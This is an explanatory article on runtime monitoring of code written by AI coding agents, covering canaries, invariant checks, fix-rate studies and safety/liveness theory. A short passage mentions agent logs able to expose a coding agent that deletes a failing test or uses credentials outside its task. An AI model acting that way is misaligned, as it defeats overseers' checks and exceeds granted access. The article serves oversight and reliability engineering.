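# Runtime Monitoring as a Backstop for Code Written by AI Agents

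## How code reaches production and what happens when checks miss a fault

Runtime monitoring measures software while it serves real users and handles real data, to find faults that earlier checks missed. Engineers call the live system production, and a measurement taken from it a runtime signal. Common signals include error rate, response time and the number of orders completed. Most of the methods come from site reliability engineering, a discipline that began at Google in 2003, when a software engineer took charge of a seven-person operations team and organised its work as a software problem. The *Introduction* to Google's book on the field attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system, and recommends releasing changes gradually, detecting problems quickly and rolling changes back safely.

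AI agents, which are language models that can edit files, run programs and submit their work, now make many of those changes. Agent-written code is code that an agent wrote and submitted as a complete change, with or without human review. Monitoring is a backstop for this code, meaning a later layer that limits harm when earlier layers fail. The fault stays in place until someone acts on the alarm, so monitoring is most useful when the alarm comes early and the fault has reached few people. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) uses "backstop" in this sense for Detectr, a Google system that groups user complaints to find outages that ordinary metrics missed.

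### A discount change, from task to merge

Suppose an online shop gives members 10% off and issues vouchers for 20% off, but customers can't use both at once. The shop gives an AI agent a one-line task to let members combine them. The task doesn't mention the shop's pricing policy, which applies the voucher to the price left after the member discount. A $100 order should therefore cost $100 × 0.90 × 0.80 = $72, but the agent's code adds the two percentages and charges $70.

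The agent submits its edit as a pull request, a proposed change that is checked before anyone merges it into the shared codebase. The pre-deployment checks are all the steps that can stop the change before it reaches production. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can catch an undefined variable or a known insecure pattern. Tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare each result with an expected value, so they catch changes that break behaviour someone specified in a test. Review, by a person or a second model, is the main chance to catch a change based on a misreading of the task.

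The discount edit passes all of these checks. Adding two percentages is valid code, so static analysis raises no warning. The agent wrote the test for the new function and set the expected value to $70, so it passes. The reviewing model receives the same one-line task, in which "combine" could plausibly mean "add". A person glances at the short edit, sees that every automated check passed, and approves it.

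Passing tests are weak evidence that code is correct, even when people wrote the tests. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced human-written changes in open-source projects with model-written ones and re-ran each project's own test suite. They inspected all 212 changes by hand and found that a high pass rate did not guarantee correct code. Some of the incorrect changes were empty patches, in which the model had altered nothing. GPT-4o, which is now an old model, had the most passing suites, so the study is a better guide to the limits of test suites than to current agents.

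### Why the checks can miss the same fault

A second check reduces the number of faults that reach production only if it catches some that the first misses. The share that gets past both is the share the first misses multiplied by the share of those that the second also misses. If each check misses 10% of faults and the misses are independent, 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, so 1% get through, or 10 out of 1,000 faulty changes. If both checks miss the same faults, the second catches none of those the first missed, and 10% get through, or 100 out of 1,000.

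When one model writes the code, the tests and the review, there is good reason to expect something close to the worse figure. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty solutions that five language models had written to Python exercises. They then had the same models write tests, either in the session that already held the faulty code or in a fresh session given only the task description. The first set of tests detected about 14% of the faults and the second 25%. The researchers had deliberately kept faults that were hard to expose, so both rates are probably low for everyday work, and the gap is the more useful result. Line coverage, the share of code lines that the tests run, was above 95% in both cases and did not explain the gap. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the tests' expected values do. The discount test has this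 problem, since it runs the faulty line but expects the faulty price.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) found the same effect with real Java bugs. Eleven models wrote tests for 318 methods, working from either the buggy or the repaired version. The share of tests that could find the bug fell from 8.51% with the repaired version to 2.98% with the buggy one, while the share that required the buggy behaviour rose from 0.46% to 3.84%. Models that wrote more bug-finding tests from correct code also tended to write more bug-confirming tests from buggy code, with a correlation of 0.90. This gives no reason to think that skill alone removes the problem, though the models date from 2025 and newer ones may behave differently. When models first described what the method should do and then wrote tests from that description alone, the share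 of bug-finding tests partly recovered, to 4.50%.

The evidence on review is more mixed. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models write solutions to 116 programming problems and then review them without running any code. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired three of its own drafts and broke three others, so its pass rate stayed at 91.4%. GPT-5.5 raised its pass rate from 71.6% to 84.5% by reviewing its own drafts. Review by a different model did not guarantee improvement, since GPT-5.5 lowered the pass rate of Claude's drafts to 82.8%. A model can evidently catch some of its own mistakes on a second reading, but it is probably worse at catching mistakes that come from misinterpreting the task, because it rereads the same wording.

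*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured the overlap more directly, using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work, a third of them code. Two separate reviews by the model that had produced the work found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one such review plus one by a model from another developer found 56.7%. The improvement may reflect the outside model's skill as a reviewer rather than its independence, because the mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by the outside model. Some of the same-model records also lack raw output, so the comparison needs repeating.

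Changing the model does not make errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of more than 350 models, found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer. Agreement was higher among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, and code review may differ. Still, a team that swaps in a second strong model should expect the true figure to lie between the 1% and the 10%.

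Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google conclude from this that the agent that generates source code must work in isolation from the agent that defines the tests or reviews the result. For the discount change, isolation would help only if the second agent also received better information. Given the same one-line task, it could easily add the percentages again. If it worked from the pricing policy, it would expect $72, and the faulty code would fail its test.

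Human review ought to catch the fault, since a person at the shop may know the policy, but reviewers have little time. A reviewer with two hours a day for eight changes has fifteen minutes for each. If agents quadruple the number of changes, that falls to under four minutes, and at ten times the volume it falls to ninety seconds. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, line-by-line review stops scaling in this four- to tenfold range, and reviewers tire and rubber-stamp changes. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that large organisations were short of review capacity before agents arrived, and that a compact edit with passing tests may not show a reviewer whether those tests exercised the behaviour that mattered. A reviewer without time to work out the right price relies on the test result, and so misses whatever the tests miss.

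*Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals and reports that AI adoption was associated with faster but less stable software delivery. Harvey and DeBellis attribute the instability to more changes passing through weak controls, but a survey cannot separate that cause from others. It also does not give a fault rate for agent-written code.

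### Canary, full release and monitoring

Even well-informed, independent tests would still run outside production. The shop's test database might hold twenty invented customers, none with an unusual voucher. Google's *Canarying Releases* says that test environments never match production completely and that some defects will reach users. Hilton (2017), of Google's reliability team, wrote that live traffic "has a way of surprising us", and the team now assumes that any new release may contain a bug.

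In a canary release, a team applies a change to a small share of traffic and compares it with the old version before going further. Site reliability engineers made staged release a standing rule, and Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* requires it for every nonemergency rollout, including changes to configuration. Each stage has a bake time, the minimum time a change must run there before it moves to the next.

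Say the shop takes 1,000 orders an hour, each with a list price of $100, and one order in ten combines the discounts. A canary on 5% of traffic with a bake time of one hour covers 50 orders, five of them wrong, at a total loss of $10. A crash in the new code would raise the error rate, and a slow database query would raise the response time, but the wrong price does neither. It lowers the average payment, but so would the correct change. If the affected customers would otherwise have used the voucher alone and paid $80, the correct code lowers the average across all orders by 80 cents and the faulty code by a dollar. Nobody will notice a 20-cent difference in 50 orders, so the team proceeds to full release.

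The fault is a silent failure, meaning the software gives a wrong result but reports success. The same edit contains a latent defect, a fault already in production that does nothing until rare conditions trigger it. If the shop issues a 95% clearance voucher, a member's discounts will total 105%, and the checkout will compute a price of minus $5.

After full release, the shop relies on anomaly detection, which raises an alarm when a runtime signal departs from its expected pattern. Google's reliability engineers hold that software should interpret the measurements and notify people only when they need to act. Anomaly detection is poor at separating a fault from an intended change. Papapanagiotou and colleagues note that a feature launch can easily look like a failure, and in the shop's case the launch hides a real one.

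An invariant check suits this fault better. It tests live data against a rule that must always hold, such as debits equalling credits in a ledger. If the shop's rule is that no order may cost less than the pricing policy allows, the first $70 order breaks it. Somebody has to write the rule from the policy, though, because an agent that derived the minimum price from its own code would set it at $70.

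Without such a check, the fault might go unnoticed until the finance team compares discounts with the marketing budget, three days after full release. Detection latency is the time from a fault's first harmful effect to the alarm that reveals it. Here it is about 73 hours, counted from the canary, where the harm began. Exposure is the number of requests, users or records that the faulty change reaches before someone stops it. Here it is 7,205 orders, which the shop has undercharged by a total of $14,410.

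Rollback returns production to the previous version of the code or configuration. Reliability engineers value it because it ends the harm before anyone has understood the cause. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes a thoroughly tested release that took down a critical service for only four minutes because the engineer responsible reversed it immediately. Rollback is simplest when no later change depends on the faulty one. If the shop put the new calculation behind a feature flag, a switch that turns a piece of code on or off without a new release, it can disable that calculation alone. It can also roll forward, which means correcting the fault with a new change, in this case by replacing the addition with multiplication. None of these methods recovers the $14,410 already lost.

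The engineer in Google's story received two bonuses and applause from colleagues, which makes sense only under the last of the practices, the blameless postmortem. This is a written analysis of an incident, meant to identify the conditions behind a failure rather than a person to punish. Google's reliability teams took the approach from healthcare and avionics, reasoning that people who fear punishment hide problems. For the discount fault, the shop would investigate why the task omitted the pricing policy and why the only test of the new price came from the agent that wrote the code. To find out, it needs a provenance record, which identifies the agent, model version, instructions and reviewer involved in the change.

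### Monitoring the software and monitoring the agent

Monitoring the software an agent wrote is different from monitoring the agent while it works, though people often confuse the two. Agent monitoring covers the commands an agent runs, the files it opens and the reasoning it writes down. Papapanagiotou and colleagues, for example, want every agent that acts on Google's production systems to log the signals it used, the hypotheses it considered, its reasons for an action and its confidence. Such logs can expose a coding agent that deletes a failing test or uses credentials outside its task.

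The agent's log would reveal very little about the discount fault. It would show an orderly run in which the agent found the right function, added two percentages and wrote a test, which the code passed. The evidence of the fault is in the order data, which do not exist until customers start paying, after the agent has finished. Conversely, if the agent had copied customer records while writing a correct discount function, measurements of prices or error rates would not reveal the copying.

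## How often agent-written code needs fixing after release

The amount of work left for runtime monitoring depends on how many changes a team releases and what share of them are faulty. Companies rarely publish that share, but open-source projects keep their full history public, so researchers have searched them for later changes that repair earlier ones.

### Follow-up fixes in open-source projects

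The most direct count comes from *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), which followed 6,774 merged pull requests in 891 popular projects. Five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) wrote these pull requests between December 2024 and July 2025. The researchers compared them with 5,044 pull requests written by people.

A later change counted as a possible fix if the project merged it within 30 days, its label marked it as a fix, and it edited at least one of the same files as the earlier change. Files that almost every change touches, such as changelogs, did not count. These conditions still matched many unrelated changes, because two changes in a busy project often touch the same file within a month by coincidence. Two of the researchers read 50 pairs of changes and judged whether the second repaired something the first had introduced.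 They agreed on 45. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the other 4,716 pairs. One researcher rechecked a sample and found that 54 of the 60 fixes the model had confirmed were real.

Of the 4,505 agent-written changes with a full 30 days of later history, 22.9% had a possible fix, but only 4.5% (203 changes) had a verified one. Allowing for the model's errors lowers that to 4.1%. The method misses some repairs, such as those in a different file or after the 30 days, so Takerngsaksiri and colleagues treat the verified rates as minimums. It also misses faults that nobody notices, such as a latent defect like the shop's negative price if nothing triggers it that month.

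To compare agents with people, the researchers cut both groups off at the same date in June 2025. Within that window, 74 of 2,012 agent-written changes (3.68%) had a verified fix, compared with 95 of 4,063 human-written ones (2.34%).

The researchers express the difference as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it didn't. The odds are 74 ÷ 1,938, or about 1 to 26, for agents and 95 ÷ 3,968, or about 1 to 42, for people, which gives a ratio of 1.59. Because some projects fix more of everything, the researchers also compared changes only with others in the same project, which gave 1.62. The 95% confidence interval for that figure, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, runs from 1.10 to 2.39. Agent-written changes in these projects probably did need more fixes, but the odds could have been only slightly higher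 or more than double.

The comparison mostly covers Codex and Devin, which account for nearly all of the 74, because in the shared window Copilot had no verified fixes and Cursor had only four changes. These agents are now well over a year old. Newer agents are more capable, but teams also give them larger tasks, and data from 2025 can't show which effect is stronger.

About 45 of every 1,000 agent-written changes needed a fix within 30 days. For both agents and people, half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week. The faults began earlier than the fixes, because someone had to notice each fault, write the repair and merge it. Even so, a bake time of an hour or a day would probably end before many of the faults were noticed.

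The signals available at the merge only weakly predicted which changes would later need a fix. Across all projects, those changes looked almost the same as the others in review time, number of review comments and amount of rework. Within a single project, the number of commits, the saved steps that make up a change, was more informative. A change with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix, even after adjusting for the number of files. A team could reasonably give a longer bake time to a change with twenty commits than to one with two.

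### Whether agent-written code lasts as long

Other researchers have measured how long merged lines of code stay unchanged. They usually report a hazard ratio, which here compares the rates at which agent-written and human-written lines change, counting only lines that haven't changed yet. A hazard ratio of 1.5 means that an agent-written line that has lasted until today is 50% more likely than a human-written one to change tomorrow.

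Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They found no clear difference between agent-written and human-written lines in the rate of changes of any kind (hazard ratio 1.11, confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). Agent-written lines did have a higher rate of corrective changes, which include bug fixes, security fixes and reversals (hazard ratio 1.49, confidence interval 1.05 to 2.12). By 180 days after the merge, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones. These results are consistent with those on follow-up fixes, which came from earlier data and a different method.

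Xia and Miller also found that results varied widely between projects. Of the six project characteristics they tested, only the share of pull requests merged without review had a statistically significant link to the variation. Each increase of ten percentage points in that share was associated with a roughly 6% higher hazard ratio for changes of any kind. The link is only just significant, and projects that skip review may differ in other ways. Still, it suggests that a team with little review should expect more work for its monitoring than the averages imply.

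*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) gives reasons to be careful with all such comparisons. It analyzes 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways, each using a defensible set of measurement choices. For agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, 24 of 44 analyses showed the code lasting longer than human code, 19 showed no difference, and one showed it changing sooner. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the method.

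One pull request contains 41.7% of all the Devin lines, and hardly any of those lines changed. If every line counts equally, that pull request dominates the result, and Devin's hazard ratio is 0.90. The ratio is 1.19 if every pull request counts equally, and 1.56 if the unit is a block of neighbouring lines. All three ratios are valid measures of different things, but a reader who saw only the first could draw the opposite conclusion from a reader who saw only the second or third.

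How the study calculated uncertainty mattered as much. A single commit can rewrite hundreds of lines in one project, so those lines are not independent evidence. Rahman and colleagues found that Devin's code changed sooner in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects when they treated the lines as independent. That number fell to 3, about what chance would produce, when they allowed for lines in the same project changing together. Comparisons within projects found no difference, but only 31 projects contained both kinds of code, so these comparisons could have detected only a difference of roughly threefold or larger.

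The result for corrective changes also depends on the method. Rahman and colleagues applied a design close to Xia and Miller's to their own data. The hazard ratio was 0.68, in the agents' favour, when they identified corrective changes by keywords in commit messages, and 1.37 when they used language models. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from 1. Keywords are an unreliable guide because developers use "fix" loosely, as in one commit that began with the word but only restyled the code. Xia and Miller used rules first and a language model for unclear cases, and their labels closely matched a person's in a check of 100 commits, so their finding may well be more reliable than the keyword result suggests.

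Rahman and colleagues also estimated, after correcting for labelling errors, that about a quarter of later commits to each kind of code fixed a defect. This is compatible with the other two studies, because agent-written changes could attract more fixes without raising that share if they also attracted more edits of other kinds. On balance, the evidence favours a modestly higher rate of fixes for agent-written code in 2025. For monitoring, verified fixes are a better guide than how long code survives unchanged, because people often change sound code to add features, and a wrong line that nobody notices can last for years.

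### Who repairs agent-written code

Agents seem to repair their own recent mistakes, while people do most of the longer-term upkeep. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied 263 verified fixes made within 30 days. The agent that wrote the faulty change submitted 69.6% of them, people submitted 27.4%, and other agents submitted 3.0%. Rahman and colleagues counted edits of every kind to agent-written code over at least five months and found that people made 87.7% of the later commits.

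Quick repairs by the same agent shorten the time a fault stays in place, but the agent can carry its original mistake into the repair, just as it can into its tests. Suppose the shop's agent receives a report that an order came to minus $5. It could set a minimum price of zero and leave the wrong addition in place, so negative totals would disappear while the shop went on undercharging. Rahman and colleagues suspect that reviewers look less carefully at a follow-up from the same agent than at a new contribution, though they have not tested this. A team should treat such a repair as a new release, with its own canary and bake time.

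### What companies report

Evidence from companies is closer to production but weaker in other ways. The best-known source is the 2025 survey by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. DORA's estimate, as quoted by the analyst firm RedMonk, is that if two people have similar traits, environments and processes, the one who uses AI more will report less stable delivery but higher code quality. Both could be true if better code arrives faster than a team can safely release it. But respondents rated their own work, so the higher quality ratings could also reflect a tendency to think well of code one has just produced.

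Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the survey measures effects in standard deviations from the mean, so its results are relative and don't translate into a number of extra incidents. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) builds on the 2025 research and isn't a new annual survey. It predicts that most organisations will go through a temporary period of instability when they adopt AI. Its sample calculator, as InfoQ (2026) reports, assumes that the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6%, at a cost of $344,000 in downtime. Companies should replace these percentages with their own, as they aren't evidence of AI's effects.

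The most alarming figure comes from Faros, a company that sells tools for measuring software teams. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* puts AI's effect on incidents per pull request at +242.7% in its 2026 data, which makes incidents about 3.4 times as frequent. Bugs per developer rose by 54% and pull requests merged per developer by 16.2%. If these figures describe the same developers, incidents per developer rose about fourfold (3.43 × 1.16 = 3.98). More faulty code alone doesn't easily explain why incidents rose so much more than bugs. Companies may have started recording incidents more thoroughly, the bugs may have become more serious, or something else about the companies may have changed. Faros has no earlier figure for incidents to compare with, and it benefits when customers worry about this problem.

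Undo, which sells debugging software, surveyed 300 leaders and reported that 81% had experienced an incident linked to AI. That figure doesn't measure how often incidents happen, because a company with one in ten thousand changes counts the same as a company with one a week. The survey also has no comparison with code written by people, and nearly every company could presumably name an incident linked to such code. Such surveys record what respondents attribute to AI, and people can disagree about the cause of even an incident they know well, as they have over outages at Amazon.

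More recent data suggest that some early problems have eased. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), a newsletter from the software-testing company CircleCI, draws on 22 million automated test runs from August 2026. It reports that success rates on the main branch, the shared version of the code that teams release from, had recovered from a five-year low. CircleCI is also a vendor, and the tests run before deployment, so the data don't show that incidents fell. They are still a reason not to assume that the 2025 trend continued.

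### From a follow-up fix to a production incident

The open-source figures count repairs, not incidents. A developer may notice a mistake an hour after the merge and fix it before anyone has run the code. Many open-source projects are libraries, whose changes reach users only after the maintainers publish a new version and someone installs it. Some incidents also involve no repair, because a company can end them by switching off a feature flag. Silent failures may go a long time without producing either a fix or an incident report.

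A fault also needs the right conditions before it does harm. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, ran the static-analysis tool SonarQube on 1,210 merged bug fixes that agents had written. The tool flagged new problems in 190 of them. Nearly nine in ten of the 1,190 flags concerned maintainability, such as repeated text or tangled logic, and only 48 were possible bugs. Almost half of these were function calls with the wrong number of arguments. In Python such a call usually crashes, but only when the program reaches that line, so a mistake in a rarely used refund page could go unnoticed for months. The study included no human-written changes for comparison, so it doesn't show that agents make these mistakes more often than people do.

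Production figures can also be much higher than 4.5%. In the DORA survey, Google (2025) asked respondents what percentage of their changes to production degraded the service and then needed a remedy, such as a rollback or an urgent repair. The median answer for this change failure rate was between 8% and 16%, and only about 17% of respondents put it at 4% or less. Google also asked what percentage of deployments were unplanned and made to address a bug that users could see, and nearly half of respondents put this above 16%. These figures are respondents' estimates and cover all changes, not only those written by AI agents.

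Part of the difference may come from what each source counts as one change. If a company releases ten pull requests together, the release fails if any of them is faulty. If each has a 1% chance of causing an incident, independently of the rest, the release has about a 9.6% chance of failing (1 − 0.99¹⁰). At 4% each, the chance is about 33.5%. A team that compares its own failure rate with a published one should first check whether each rate is per pull request or per release. Releasing changes separately makes a faulty one much easier to identify and reverse, though it doesn't improve the code.

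### What happens when the number of changes grows

Suppose 4% of a team's changes are faulty when they reach production, a round number close to the open-source figure for agents. At 50 changes a week, two faulty changes get through. If agents raise the volume to 200 a week and the rate stays the same, eight get through. To get back to two, the team would have to cut the fault rate to 1%.

The growth in volume matters more than the difference between agents and people. At the open-source rates, 50 human-written changes a week would need about 1.2 follow-up fixes, and 200 agent-written changes would need about 7.4. If the agents matched the human rate, 200 changes would still need 4.7. A better agent would help, but a team that quadruples its output should expect more faults even if the agent's fault rate is no higher than that of its human colleagues.

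More frequent faults also mean that more are live at once. The average number of live faults is the number that arrive per day multiplied by the days each one lasts. If each lasts two days, two faults a week gives an average of about 0.6 live faults, and eight a week gives about 2.3. When several are live together, a rise in the error rate may have more than one cause, so reversing the most likely change may not fix the problem. To keep the average at 0.6 with 200 changes a week, the team would have to find and stop each fault within half a day.

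The published rates come from other people's projects and older agents, so a team should measure its own. Confident Commit notes that the number of separate lines of work under automated test on a typical day rose by 40% between the first quarter of 2026 and August, so a rate measured last winter may now apply to a much larger volume of work. The team needs a provenance record for each change, to separate agent-written code from the rest, and a fixed rule for what counts as a fault. A reasonable rule is to count any change that someone reversed, switched off or repaired because it gave users a wrong result or a worse service.

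Fault rates from small samples are unreliable. Eight faults in 200 changes is 4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 8%, so a jump from one week to the next may be chance. A team would need roughly 2,500 changes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 3.68% against 2.34%. At 200 agent-written changes a week, that would take about three months. The count should include faults that a canary stopped early, recorded separately from those that reached everyone. If the team leaves them out, better canaries will lower the count even when the agent's code has not improved.

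## What runtime signals catch and what they miss

Runtime monitoring can reveal a fault only if the fault changes something the team measures. In *WhatsCode*, Mao, Kapus and colleagues (2025) describe 25 months of AI-assisted development at WhatsApp and sort the failures they saw into four categories: misinterpreted context, subtle logic errors, unintended side effects and hallucinated solutions. They observed similar bug rates in AI-generated and human-written code, but warn that AI-generated code can pass basic validation and still contain logic flaws that appear only under specific runtime conditions. A call to a function that the model invented usually crashes the first time it runs, while a misread task, like the one behind the shop's discount fault, may raise no error.

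### Errors, response time and resource use

The error rate, the share of requests that fail, is usually the fastest signal that code has stopped working. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Firecrawl, a popular web-scraping tool. The agent Devin added a call that used an undefined variable, so the function crashed whenever that line ran. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later. A crash leaves a clear record, but the record helps only if someone monitors the machine where the crash happens.

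A team that watches only the overall error rate can miss even a complete failure of one page. Suppose the shop's site handles 100,000 requests an hour, of which 500 normally fail, and a new fault breaks every request to the refund page, which gets 20 an hour. The overall error rate rises from 0.50% to 0.52%, which looks like noise. But the refund page's error rate rises to 100%, so a team that measures each page separately will see the fault after a few requests.

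The error rate can't reveal wrong results or failures that the code catches and hides. It also misses requests that never reach the server, such as an order a customer couldn't submit because the payment button did nothing.

Response time shows slow database queries, overloaded services and calls that never get a reply. Liu and colleagues found that Devin had written a web request without a timeout, a limit on how long the program waits. If the other service stops answering, the program can wait forever. The request never returns an error, so the error rate may stay flat while waiting requests pile up.

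An average can hide a delay that affects only a few requests. If 980 of 1,000 checkouts take 0.2 seconds and 20 take 5 seconds, the average is about 0.3 seconds. The delay is clear in the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of requests finish, which is 5 seconds.

Tracking memory, processor load and open connections reveals faults that build up gradually. If a change leaks 100 MB of memory an hour on a server with 8 GB to spare, the server will run out after about 80 hours, long after a one-hour bake time. If each release restarts the server and frees the memory, a team whose agents release several times a day might not see the leak until a holiday weekend, when releases stop.

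### Business measures and invariant checks

Counts of completed orders, payments and sign-ups can reveal faults that don't change the technical signals. The dead payment button lowers the number of completed orders but causes no failed requests on the server.

Small faults are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. If the shop averages 1,000 orders an hour and customers order independently, chance alone will typically move the count by about 32, the square root of 1,000. A fault that blocks 10% of orders removes 100 and should stand out within an hour, but one that blocks 2% removes only 20. Real demand also changes with the weather, advertising and the time of day, so a fault often has to be larger still to be noticeable. Some faults even raise the order count, because customers who pay $70 instead of $72 may well order more.

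How much an invariant check finds depends on how strict its rule is. A rule that no price may be negative would catch the minus $5 order but not the $70 one.

Some useful rules compare two records that should match, so nobody has to work out the right value for each case. The shop can compare its order confirmations with the orders in its database. If it confirmed 1,000 orders and the database holds 990, ten are missing, whatever status the code reported.

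People can only write rules for problems they have thought of. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that Wu owns and built with Claude. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 invariant checks, which automatically check the system's own rules. Wu reviewed 15 of the failures and found that the existing checks could not have fully caught any of them. This is largely because of how Wu chose the cases, since a failure that promptly set off an alarm would not have counted as silent. More informatively, in 12 of the 15 cases the checks did not cover the relevant aspect of the system at all. The checks that Wu added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat in 13 cases, so a team can expect invariant checks to be better at stopping a known fault from returning than at finding a new kind.

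### Security signals and user complaints

Security monitoring looks for behaviour that a program shouldn't need, such as a connection to a new network destination, a request for wider permissions, or a jump in the number of customer records it reads. If the team keeps a list of allowed destinations, the first connection to any other can raise an alarm. This would catch an agent-written change that sends data to an unexpected outside service, but not one that writes customers' addresses to a logging service the shop already uses.

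A vulnerability usually produces no signal until someone exploits it. Liu and colleagues describe a GitHub Copilot change to Microsoft's Data Formulator that inserted a user-supplied table name directly into a database query. An attacker who controlled that name could have added malicious commands. Ordinary names would not have revealed the problem, and the code stayed in the project for several weeks before the maintainer removed it.

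An attack can look like routine use. If an agent writing code for an online shop leaves out the check that an order belongs to the person viewing it, a customer can open other people's orders by changing a number in the web address. Each page loads quickly and without an error. To detect this attack, the shop would have to record who opened each order and compare that with who placed it.

Customers can notice wrong results that no rule covers, because they have their own expectations, but they report only some of these errors. The shop's customers pay $2 less than they should and have little reason to complain. Suppose instead that the shop advertises 15% off and the code takes off only 10%. Customers with $100 orders pay $90 rather than $85, and some will object. If the fault affects 100 orders an hour and one customer in 200 complains, a complaint arrives every two hours on average. Support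 staff then have to recognise that several complaints share a cause, a task that Google's Detectr automates.

Staff who deliberately read the output may do better than customers who happen to complain. In Wu's system, a person noticed roughly 70% of the silent failures, which had lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, by looking at the output as a user would. Wu now sets aside 30 minutes a week to check the output this way. The share would probably be lower at a company whose developers seldom use their own product. Also, much of the output in Wu's system is text, and a reader can spot a strange paragraph more easily than a price that is $2 too low.

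The table matches common faults with the signals most likely to reveal them.

| Fault | Most useful signal | Earliest alarm | What can hide the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a missing function | Error rate of that page | First time the line runs | Low traffic, or code that discards the error |
| Request without a timeout | Slowest response times, open connections | Minutes after the other service stops answering | An average across all requests |
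| Memory leak | Memory use | Hours to days | Restarts from frequent releases |
| Dead payment button | Completed orders | Minutes to hours | Ordinary changes in demand |
| Wrong price | Invariant check written from the pricing policy | First wrong order | A rule copied from the faulty code |
| Failed save reported as a success | Comparison of confirmations with stored orders | Next comparison | Monitoring that relies on the reported status |
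| Scheduled job that never runs | Check that the result exists by a deadline | When the deadline passes | The absence of any error or log entry |
| Data sent to a new destination | List of allowed destinations | First connection | A destination already on the list |
| Missing ownership check | Record of who opened whose orders | First improper view | Requests that look normal |
| Misleading text | Complaints, or staff who read the output | Hours to weeks | Users who don't notice or don't report it |

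### What a monitor can detect in principle

More measurements would close some of these gaps, but a monitor has limits that no amount of data removes. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that meet some requirement. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, while a liveness property requires that something good eventually does.

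Let σ be a run and σᵢ its first i states. P is a safety property if every run that violates it reaches a point after which no continuation β can put things right:

σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

"No order ships before the customer pays" is a safety property. Once an unpaid order has shipped, no later event can undo the violation, so a monitor that has recorded events up to that point has enough information to raise an alarm.

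With a liveness property, every finite beginning α has some continuation that meets the requirement:

∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P

"Every paid order eventually ships" is a liveness property. An order that has waited a month might still ship tomorrow, so no finite observation can prove a violation. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property, and a monitor can prove violations of only the safety part.

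In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider applied this to mechanisms that watch a program and stop it before it breaks a rule. He showed that they can enforce only safety properties, because they have no information about what the program will do next or might have done instead. A monitor that only raises alarms has the same limit if its alarms must be certain. Anomaly detection can go further only by accepting some false alarms, because a long delay, for example, may suggest that an order will never ship but doesn't prove it.

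Adding a deadline often avoids the problem. In Schneider's example, the requirement that nobody wait forever for a shared resource becomes a safety property once it sets a maximum wait. The shop could likewise require every paid order to ship within five days.

Deadlines are especially useful for detecting work that never starts. In Wu's system, a new daily analysis job passed its tests but never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule. It produced no errors or log entries. A rule that the analysis must exist by nine each morning would have revealed the problem on the first day.

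Deadlines don't help with information flow, which concerns what someone could learn about one piece of data from another. Suppose the shop's pricing must not depend on a customer's home address. A record of one order at $72 can't show whether a different address would have produced a different price. Schneider points out that the answer depends on other possible runs, so no rule that tests each run alone can express this requirement exactly. The shop could bar the pricing code from reading addresses, but that stricter rule would also stop the code from calculating delivery charges.

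A monitor can in principle detect the discount fault if someone states the right answer. Alpern and Schneider count partial correctness as a safety property, meaning that a program must not finish with a result that violates its postcondition, a statement of what the result must satisfy. The shop's minimum-price rule is one postcondition, and catching the 15% discount given as 10% needs another. The code calculates $90 and stores it without an error, and that price is wrong only because the shop advertised 15% off. No number of recorded orders can establish what the shop meant to charge.

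### Why agent-written code may fail quietly

Code can also hide a failure that would otherwise be easy to detect. When an operation fails, a block of code called an exception handler runs. It should retry the operation, report the failure or pass it on, but a poorly written handler discards the error and lets the program continue.

Parris argues in *AIRA* (2026) that AI-written code is more likely than human-written code to hide failures. In one example, a function that fails to save some data writes a warning to a log but still returns the status "ok". In the version Parris considers typical of people, a failed save raises an error. If the shop's checkout worked like the first version, a customer could receive a confirmation for an order that isn't in the database. The error rate would not change, and the warning would help only if someone was monitoring the log.

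To measure the pattern, Parris built a scanner to find code that hides or obscures failures. The scanner examined 955 files attributed to AI agents and 955 human-written files in the same languages and of similar size. It reported 415 high-severity findings in the agents' files (0.435 per file) and 231 in the human-written files (0.242 per file). The agents' rate was higher in JavaScript, Python and TypeScript, with the largest ratio in Python (0.293 findings per file against 0.129).

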